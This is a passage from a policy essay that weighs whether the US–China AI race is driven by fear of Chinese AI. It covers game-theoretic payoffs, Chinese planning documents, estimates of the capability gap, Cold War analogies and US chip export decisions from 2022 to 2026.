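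If a lead in AI would be permanent, a state has the most reason to race, but its rival also has the most reason to stop it. The lead might instead be temporary, or the rival might be able to defend itself. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would soon erase any lead, and the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Either condition would make war less likely, but it would also weaken the case for racing by reducing the value of winning.

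The critics' argument amounts to changing the payoffs in the opening game so that a race by both countries would probably end in disaster, and would be worse than letting China go ahead alone.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3 | 2 |
| The United States races | 4 | 0 |

Holding back is now worth 3 − q and racing is worth 4 − 4q, so racing is better only when q is less than one third. The threshold is the same as before, but the advice is reversed, and news that China is racing should now make the United States hold back. Baliga and Sjöström (2019) reach a similar result in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*. In their model, toughness on one side encourages toughness on the other when conflict does little damage and striking first brings a large advantage. Otherwise it encourages restraint.

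So the two sides of the policy debate disagree mainly about whether a race by both countries is worse than a Chinese victory. Vice President Vance's worry about being at the mercy of Chinese AI fits the first table, in which being left behind is the worst result. Someone who sees a high chance of losing control of superintelligence will tend towards the second. The critics have not shown that the second table is right, because they rely mostly on argument and historical analogy.

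Abiri makes a similar argument about deregulation. He thinks abandoning safety rules to beat a rival would make a country less secure, first by leaving it open to cyberattacks and large-scale disinformation, later by making biological weapons easier to build, and eventually by hurrying the release of AGI that nobody can control. These harms count against deregulation even if it speeds up American companies.

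He also argues that good rules can make companies more innovative, citing environmental standards for cars. This is less convincing because, as he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and AI companies might respond differently. His security argument does not depend on this claim.

### Real leaders and their numbers

None of these models can show what a real leader wants. An American government that races might be in a stag hunt and think China will probably race, it might be in a prisoner's dilemma, or it might be letting companies that are racing one another set the pace. Anyone can make any of these explanations fit afterwards by choosing the right numbers. Experiments where people play these games for money could show how well players with known rewards predict each other, but they could not show what a president's rewards are.

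The models also treat each country as a single player with one set of beliefs. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on Eric Drexler's blog, points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders interpret the same uncertainty differently, even within one government. A Pentagon planner may be in a stag hunt while a supplier is in a prisoner's dilemma, and the resulting policy may not be the best choice in either game.

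*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a leader who learns his advantage has grown will give up some of it to improve safety, unless he is already as safe as he can be. Trump's refusal to slow down despite the lead he claimed in September 2026 does not fit that prediction, though he may have thought the precautions were already sufficient.

Chinese leaders' intentions are even harder to observe from Washington. But in the stag hunt, an American president has to estimate those intentions before deciding whether to race, and if he is wrong, he may start a race that neither country wanted.

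## Whether China is racing, and how accurate American beliefs about it are

Chinese leaders openly want their country to lead the world in AI, but they have published little to suggest that they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence before the United States does. Outsiders cannot be sure, because Chinese officials debate policy in private. Abiri notes that scholars must infer the government's intentions from its public messages and successive revisions of its rules. Scholars of American policy can also read transcripts of open hearings.

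### What Beijing has published

Americans who say that China is racing often quote its AI plan of July 2017, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists using a "first-mover advantage" among the plan's aims, which sounds like a race. But the economic target was only an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, found that this was close to what market forecasters already expected for China, and below their forecast for the United States. By 2026 the core AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan, according to a Bulgarian news site, Pogled.info, which cited a ministry press conference. If the ministry counts the industry as the 2017 planners did, China met its target about four years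 early, while American models were still ahead.

Xi Jinping has also led study sessions on AI for the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders. Abiri reports that at the October 2018 session he ordered China to "occup[y] the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 he called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, told officials to concentrate on applications, and warned of new risks. The Politburo had asked officials to pay attention to general AI at a meeting in April 2023, but the AI+ Initiative of 2025 is about putting AI to use and does not mention AGI. Transformer reports that China's main planning agency, writing in the *People's Daily*, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are all technologies a country can gain a great deal from without having invented them.

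China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, gives AI much more space than the previous plan did. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from 6 in the 2021 plan. It mentions general AI only briefly. In EUCLERA's English text, *15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030)*, planners promise to encourage AI agents, swarm intelligence and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that this is less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. Even so, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

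The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks it describes a tool with many uses, whereas American definitions usually compare the system with a human mind. She adds that officials left AGI out of the government's annual work report for 2026, which suggests to her that they see it as a longer-term goal.

Readers disagree about the plan's tone. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued" on AI, while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) emphasises a pledge to use "extraordinary measures". Chorzempa found military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and thought the plan strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, because both governments want to speed up AI and see it as crucial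 to strategic competition. The defence publisher Janes sees an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems for the Chinese armed forces. The documents therefore support American fears of Chinese military AI better than fears of a Chinese AGI project.

### Companies that do want AGI

Some Chinese companies are much more ambitious than the planners. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) reported that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Aschenbrenner expected this process, in which AI systems improve their own successors, to make a short lead decisive.

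But these companies have far less money than their American rivals. By the time of Transformer's article, Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, accumulating chips to train language models is the wrong approach.

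*Trump on superintelligence* reports the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, did discuss something close to superintelligence in mid-November 2026, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers think it expressed only the journal's own view. But it does show that at least some people close to the Party leadership have considered the possibility that the strongest American fears depend on.

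### Is the state gathering computing power?

A government that wanted to build AGI itself would need to control a huge amount of computing power. Transformer's article, from the spring of 2026, found no concerted move by China to do this. In June, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that Chinese agencies were drafting something closer to such a move, a plan to spend about $295 billion on data centres over five years. State telecoms companies would run most of the centres, which would form a single network by 2028, and at least 80 percent of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the plan was still in early discussions.

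Officials have described the network as a service for ordinary users. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) reports that at a conference in Shanghai in July they compared it to an electricity supply, with computing power available at the flick of a switch. Global Times' *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks*, from November, lists computing beside water, power, pipelines and logistics among the infrastructure networks that China wants to build by 2030. A grid that serves hospitals, factories and city governments spreads computing power among many users, whereas training a frontier model requires a great many chips working together on one job. The state could later direct much of a connected network to such a job, though scattered data centres would do it less efficiently. In the five-year plan, the government also promises to study the feasibility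 of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". This looks more like preparation for frontier training, but a feasibility study does not commit the government to building the clusters.

The sums are also small by American standards. The Chinese figure of $295 billion over five years averages $59 billion a year, about a twelfth of the $725 billion that leading American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because data centres cost less to build in China and the Chinese figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Adding the planned work on the power grid brings the five-year total to at least $735 billion, about what the American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

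RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. It cited an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups and tens of billions of dollars in private investment, and its analysts expected China to remain at least a close second. They thought American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were limiting Chinese developers' computing power, and that state money could not easily make up the shortfall.

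### How far behind are Chinese models?

Published estimates put the gap at several months, or at a few percent in performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated that the best Chinese or open-weight models lag by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a 2.7 percent performance gap between the top American and Chinese models. Caixin Global cites a March 2026 ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 strongest language models.

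| Measure | Gap | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 4 months | The strength of models that companies have not released |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | Performance on other kinds of work |
| Stanford AI Index | 2.7 percent | How long it would take to close the gap |
| Artificial Analysis ranking | 7 of the top 28 models are Chinese | How much better the best American models are |

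The gap between AI models can be expressed as a percentage or in months. The gap in months is the difference in scores divided by the rate at which the best score is rising. If the best score rises by 12 percent a year, a gap of 2.7 percent equals a little under three months, but if it rises by 5 percent a year, the same gap equals more than six. A small percentage may therefore mean a long delay, especially on a test that the best models have nearly mastered. The gap also depends on the task, since a company can match its rivals at chat and still trail them at long cyber operations.

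The best open-weight models are also not always the best Chinese models, because some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed. American companies may use a model internally for months before releasing it, in which case comparisons of public models understate their lead. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, because if progress speeds up, four months of it brings more improvement than it did a year earlier.

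The evidence that China is steadily closing the gap is weak, though many American commentators have described it as catching up. Abiri put the gap at about two percent in early 2025. If that figure is comparable with Stanford's 2.7 percent, the gap did not shrink over the following year. In September 2026 Qi quoted JPMorgan analysts who thought two Chinese models released that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had "landed close to the US capability frontier" at much lower cost. The analysts also said the United States still led in capability.

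Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American anxiety about China no longer depends much on measurements of how Chinese models compare. Evaluations had put Chinese models months behind throughout the previous year, yet people in Washington kept saying that China was catching up or might win. She thinks they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities, and generalize from a few striking examples to the whole industry. When she asked people there how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

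American observers may have long overestimated Chinese progress in AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a government could safely run a project to build AGI, cites evidence that Westerners have historically done so. But they have sometimes underestimated it too. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 shocked Washington because many people there had thought the company could not get so close to the leading American models with the chips it had.

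### Spreading AI or following fast

Several China specialists in Transformer's article think Beijing is trying to spread AI through the economy, and that Americans have mistaken this for a race to AGI. Sheehan says that Party leaders ask what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals within about five years, and that they thought about AI the same way six years ago. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, finds little in Chinese debate like the American story of one laboratory reaching AGI and opening a new era for humanity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are racing to make AI efficient and widely used, and to build it into physical machines. Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI says this approach suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data but few advanced chips.

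Schools are a good example of the policy. Beijing wants every schoolchild to be literate in AI by 2030, and Shanghai already requires at least 30 hours of lessons a year in each grade, according to Reuters' *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*. These lessons will do almost nothing to help China reach AGI before the United States in the next few years. They make sense for a government that expects to benefit from AI over decades, though Reuters adds that China sees AI as central to its rivalry with America.

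Sheehan and Webster describe Chinese leaders' beliefs, while Chan and Ng also describe what a chip shortage forces those leaders to do. If the shortage matters more, China might start racing for AGI once it had enough chips, and a planner in Washington would be right to worry about that now. If the beliefs matter more, China would mostly put extra chips into factories, hospitals and phones. Nobody can tell which matters more while China is still short of chips.

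Hawks reply that public plans understate what Beijing intends. Jacob Helberg, a member of the congressional commission that proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme in November 2024, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found no evidence for the claim in the commission's 793-page report. Helberg could answer that a secret project, like the original Manhattan Project, would leave no trace in public documents. But a large AI project is hard to hide completely, because it needs chips and electricity. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that American intelligence officers watch for one in data on power use and chip smuggling.

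The pseudonymous writer Gwern accepted Lovely's main point but drew a less comforting conclusion from it. In a reply, he passed on the impressions of Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had recently met investors, researchers and officials in China. Hsu found a "quiet confidence" that China could let the Americans take the risks, catch up a few years later, and make most of the money by producing AI cheaply on a large scale. He saw no Chinese Manhattan Project and no interest in an arms race.

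On this account China is a fast follower, and Gwern thinks that makes an American race pointless as well as unnecessary. If the United States reached AGI a year before China, Chinese leaders would know that it was possible and have every reason to start a crash programme. Gwern thinks the American government would be unwilling to take the steps that could make its year's lead matter, such as attacking Chinese laboratories. People who believe in a decisive strategic advantage would disagree, because they expect a year to be long enough to make the lead permanent.

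Hsu's impressions date from 2024, before R1 and the data-centre plan that Bloomberg reported. China has since put more money into AI, but it still looks more like a follower than a country trying to get to AGI first. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A company that depends on distillation can stay only a few months behind almost indefinitely, but it cannot take the lead that way.

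None of this makes China a weak competitor. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* agrees that Beijing is prioritizing wide use of AI over an exclusive focus on the frontier, but still treats the five-year plan as a warning to Europe and the United States. An official who defines winning as market share, as David Sacks does, should worry more about China's push for wide use than about a Chinese AGI project.

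### Has American pressure created the race?

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology, calls the AI arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. After Washington restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, Huawei began rebuilding the whole chip supply chain there, and Beijing retaliated by restricting its exports of critical minerals and rare earths. In the DigiChina forum, Triolo compares China's last two five-year plans. The government wrote the earlier plan before the controls and treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation. The new plan puts much more emphasis on bottlenecks and on secure control of critical technologies.

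Two other contributors to the forum link the controls to specific policies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the controls are pushing the government to pool its computing power, so that data centres with spare chips can take on work from elsewhere. Charles Sun of Yale describes incentives to buy Chinese hardware. The finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20 percent price advantage in government purchasing, and energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips.

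But Beijing wanted self-reliance before 2022. It launched Made in China 2025, a programme to upgrade manufacturing, in May 2015, and Xi was talking about the high ground in AI in 2018. ChatGPT also came out between the two plans and would have pushed AI up the agenda even without the chip controls. The controls probably made an existing policy more urgent and more expensive, though nobody can say by how much.

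A drive for self-reliance is also different from a race to AGI, and may even slow one down. RAND's analysts point out that Chinese companies short of computing power must choose between improving their models now and protecting themselves against future sanctions. In 2026 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, but by June no shipments had begun, which Bloomberg took as a sign that Beijing was increasingly confident in its own hardware. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have taken every good chip it could get. If Beijing was holding back the purchases, it was accepting slower progress now for independence later, and that sacrifice is better evidence of its priorities than the wording of a plan.

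American pressure has probably made China a more determined competitor in chips, but there is little sign so far that it has made Beijing race for AGI. Rendall and colleagues say that neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, though they think China might feel forced to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. One sign of suspicion is that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

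Chinese commentators also distrust American calls for caution. After Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that the proposal was meant to pressure China and that no company would slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called it a cover for investors' interests. A state newspaper chose these experts, so their remarks are better evidence of what the Party is happy for people to read than of what its leaders believe. But an official in Beijing who agreed with them would see an American offer of restraint as a trick, much as American hawks see Chinese offers.

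### The missile gap

The missile race that Emery-Xu and colleagues use as a case also helps test how accurate such fears are, because historians can now compare American forecasts with the number of missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957. A year later, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The agencies had good evidence that Soviet engineers could build the missiles, but very little about how many the Soviet Union was building.

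John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, and Lovely thinks it helped him win. In August 1960, an American spy satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The Soviet Union actually had four missiles, so the highest forecast for 1961 had been more than a hundred times too large.

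The correction quickly changed what American officials said. In October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the deputy defence secretary announced that the United States was far ahead. But the correction did not stop the American missile programme, which Kennedy had accelerated that spring. The Soviet Union built up its own force in the 1960s and had more land-based missiles than the United States by about 1970, so the gap Kennedy had warned of did eventually appear. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one.

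Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, explained the decision to continue in a 1967 speech. He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but enough factories to build many more, and that he had felt obliged to insure against this possibility although he had no evidence the Soviets planned to do it. He admitted that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. If his account is right, fear of the Soviet Union still drove the programme after the satellites had corrected the estimate. But McNamara was also defending his own record. The air force and its supporters in Congress had wanted even more missiles, and he had political reasons not to cut the number further.

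### The Manhattan Project without a German bomb

The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb had better grounds for their fear. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. The American intelligence mission Alsos disproved the fear in November 1944, when it captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had not even built a working reactor. The United States tested its first bomb eight months later, in July 1945, and by the end of that year the project had cost about $2 billion.

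Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the project's laboratory at Los Alamos after he heard late in 1944 that Germany had given up on a bomb. Almost none of his colleagues followed him. He later recalled that some wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared that leaving would harm their careers. Officials also had reasons to continue. James Byrnes, who ran the office in charge of war production, warned President Roosevelt in March 1945 that Congress would investigate harshly if such an expensive project failed.

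Gwern writes that once the leaders of the bomb project knew there was no German rival, the original reason for building it was "an outright propaganda lie". That is too harsh on most of the people involved, because the government did not tell them what Alsos had found. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, several of the scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious than they should have been.

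An American AI programme that began because of a sincere but mistaken fear of China could outlast that fear in the same way. By the time anyone established that China had no AGI project, the companies building the data centres, the officials running the programme and the researchers who wanted it to succeed would all have reasons to continue.

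## Chip exports to China as a test

Chip sales are the most useful single test of whether fear of China drives AI policy, because fear and commercial interest usually favour opposite decisions. Blocking a sale costs an American business money, and the sums are large even after almost four years of restrictions. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, received $7.9 billion from customers headquartered in China in the three months to July 26, 2026, about 8 percent of its revenue.

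The test isn't perfect. Some AI developers want export controls because the controls hold back Chinese competitors, so a ban is not good evidence of fear if the companies it helps brought it about. Officials who define winning as market share see chip sales as a way to compete, so a sale is not evidence against fear if the officials who approved it expected it to hold China back.

### Biden's controls

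On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, develop supercomputers and make advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. The official reason was that China could use the technology to modernise its armed forces. BNN Bloomberg's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* (2023) notes that the rules came out before ChatGPT made AI chips the most sought-after product in the industry. The timing makes political opportunism unlikely, but it also means officials thought they were giving up much less than they were.

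A year later, officials tightened the rules despite knowing the cost. The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so companies could still sell China chips that calculated quickly but communicated slowly. In October 2023 BIS switched to performance density, roughly how much computing a chip does for its size. It also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers using middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The 2023 decision is in some ways better evidence of fear than the 2022 one, because the AI boom was under way and Nvidia stood to lose far more. In December 2024 BIS added more controls on China's chip industry, again citing advanced weapons as well as AI.

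The licensing officials were less strict than the rules suggest. In December 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a report accusing BIS of approving sensitive exports too readily and putting companies' business interests first. McCaul had a partisan reason to criticise Biden's administration, but he welcomed its tighter limits on AI chips, so he was not simply accusing Democrats of being soft on China.

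Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent at the start of Biden's term to 50 percent by May 2025, according to *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu* in the Slovak magazine Trend. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure because they had pushed Chinese customers to domestic suppliers and led Beijing to invest aggressively in its own supply chain.

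A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would keep the best AI technology from foreign adversaries while sharing the benefits with partners. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle said the rule was "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" and would do nothing for security.

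The diffusion rule is weaker evidence than the earlier controls that officials were willing to make sacrifices. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. By then Raimondo and her colleagues would be out of office, leaving their successors to deal with the angry companies.

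Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the rule, but they did not formally repeal it until November 2026. Chipmakers and some foreign governments gained from this. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips in the country without a licence. The bureau's announcement, in *News and Updates*, mentioned the Emirates' promise to match the investment with spending on AI infrastructure in the United States.

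### The H20 and a 15 percent share

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within Biden's limits. It is much less powerful than the company's best chips but good at inference, which means running trained models. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 as the trade war escalated, and Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion loss. In July, after Huang met Trump, the administration reversed the ban.

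Officials explained the reversal in several ways. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they had put the H20 "in the trade deal with the magnets", meaning the United States had eased controls to get Chinese rare earths, which are used in powerful magnets. In the same interview, he said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the sales part of "a mosaic", although he had told lawmakers in June that there was "no quid pro quo" of chips for rare earths, according to Today Headline's *Washington China hawks slam US approval of H20 chip sales*.

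In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down (Sky News Arabia, *أميركا تدرس الحصول على مقابل تراخيص تصدير منتجات جديدة*). Bessent said the money would help pay off the national debt and called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries (Business Standard, *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent*, 2025).

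The payment to the Treasury did not make the H20 any less dangerous, so if the chip threatened national security in April, it still did in August. If it was harmless, the April ban needs another explanation, such as a wish to put pressure on Beijing in the trade war. An official could reply that the risk was real but small enough to accept in return for the payment. That official would still have feared China, but would have treated the danger as one item in a bargain.

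The deal brought in less than hoped. According to Phenomenal World, Chinese officials took offence at the word "addicted" and told developers to avoid the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

### The H200 and a 25 percent payment

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip, and that the government would take 25 percent. Around the same time, Congress dropped a clause from the annual defence law that would have made chip companies serve American buyers before foreign ones. Nvidia had opposed the clause, although it had supporters in both parties, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

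BIS posted the H200 rule on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. Until then BIS had presumed that it would deny any application to sell such chips to China. Under the new rule it considers each application separately if the chip falls below set limits on processing power and memory speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives the main conditions:

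- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory has to check the chips before they leave the country.
- The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

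None of these conditions concerns the 25 percent payment, although lawyers writing in JD Supra say the government received it in exchange for allowing the sales.

The official reasons differed again. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In the rule itself, BIS gives national security as the main benefit, and it used that classification to exempt the rule from a presidential order limiting new regulations. BIS therefore had a reason to cite security whether or not security was the motive.

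By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The figures come from a House committee report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The approvals included 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

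But few of the chips reached China. On July 14 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that only a very small number of H200s had gone there, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping them despite its licences, and Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies that were trying to build their own chips.

The small number of shipments is therefore poor evidence that the Trump administration was cautious. The approvals are a better guide to what its officials were willing to sell.

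### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting time over the internet on chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that export rules did not cover this kind of service.

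That changed on November 16, 2026, when BIS issued a rule on remote access. (The law firm WilmerHale dates it a day earlier.) Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to get a licence.

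Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that reports its purchases. BIS exempted computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

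American chipmakers lose some sales under the rule, and data-centre operators abroad could lose their Chinese customers. Alibaba said the rule might affect part of its overseas expansion, according to *特朗普稱美國只願向中國賣舊款晶片 全面協議仍在磋商* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, even though the administration had a diplomatic reason to wait.

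The rule's timing was partly due to a scandal at Nvidia. Huang had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. He resigned on November 12 after the press reported that American officials suspected the executive of passing information to Beijing. The allegation is unproven, and China's Foreign Ministry denies it. Lawyers had been expecting the rule for some time, so the idea probably predated the scandal. But the scandal removed the most influential opponent of tighter controls and gave the administration a reason to look tough that week.

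### Bessent against Lutnick

The day after Huang resigned, Bessent complained on television that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. American officials were investigating whether the company had helped smuggle chips into China, which Megaspeed denies doing. Bessent said that Lutnick's Commerce Department "has the pen" and that reporters should ask it about the delay, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

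The quarrel continued when BIS, which is part of Lutnick's department, announced the remote-access rule and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* said officials in Beijing also saw divisions in the administration behind the new restrictions.

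Trump said of the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick that one wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blow-up", and that he understood both. He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed because acting could have caused one, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*.

If Trump is right, Lutnick also acted out of fear of China, but he feared what Beijing might do in a trade war. China can cut off rare earths and other minerals that American factories need, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. Fear of losing these minerals leads officials to sell China more chips, whereas fear of Chinese AI leads them to sell fewer. Lutnick's 2025 remark about the magnets also fits this explanation. A loose chip policy may therefore show that an administration fears losing China's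 minerals more than it fears China's AI.

Bessent's position had shifted. In August 2025 he praised the revenue-sharing deal. That November he said Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips, then its best, once they were two to four steps behind its top chips, perhaps in 12 or 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. On November 13, 2026 he said Trump had made clear that China should get nothing above the H100. But the administration had been licensing the more powerful H200 for months, and a week later Bessent called the H200 the limit.

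On November 20, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent played down the dispute, saying that administration officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to The Straits Times. But Trump's instructions were vague enough for Lutnick and Bessent to follow them in opposite directions, so the dispute may still have been important.

Trump was vague again that afternoon. "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go," he told reporters (AsiaOne, *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China*, 2026). He did not say which chips counted as older, and added that the two governments were discussing a "very comprehensive deal" (The News International, *Trump says only older US chips should go to China*, 2026). He gave up little by saying he could accept no sales, because Nvidia had already stopped shipping the H200. He also pointed out the drawback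 of not selling China chips: "they'll make them themselves" (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

### Applying the tests

The table sets each decision beside its effect on American companies and the most plausible motives other than fear of Chinese AI.

| Decision | Effect on American companies | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|
| Controls of 2022 and 2023 | Chipmakers lost much of the Chinese market | Protecting American AI developers, though this mattered less before ChatGPT |
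| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Little, because nobody enforced it | Leaving a record of toughness |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion | Pressure in the trade war |
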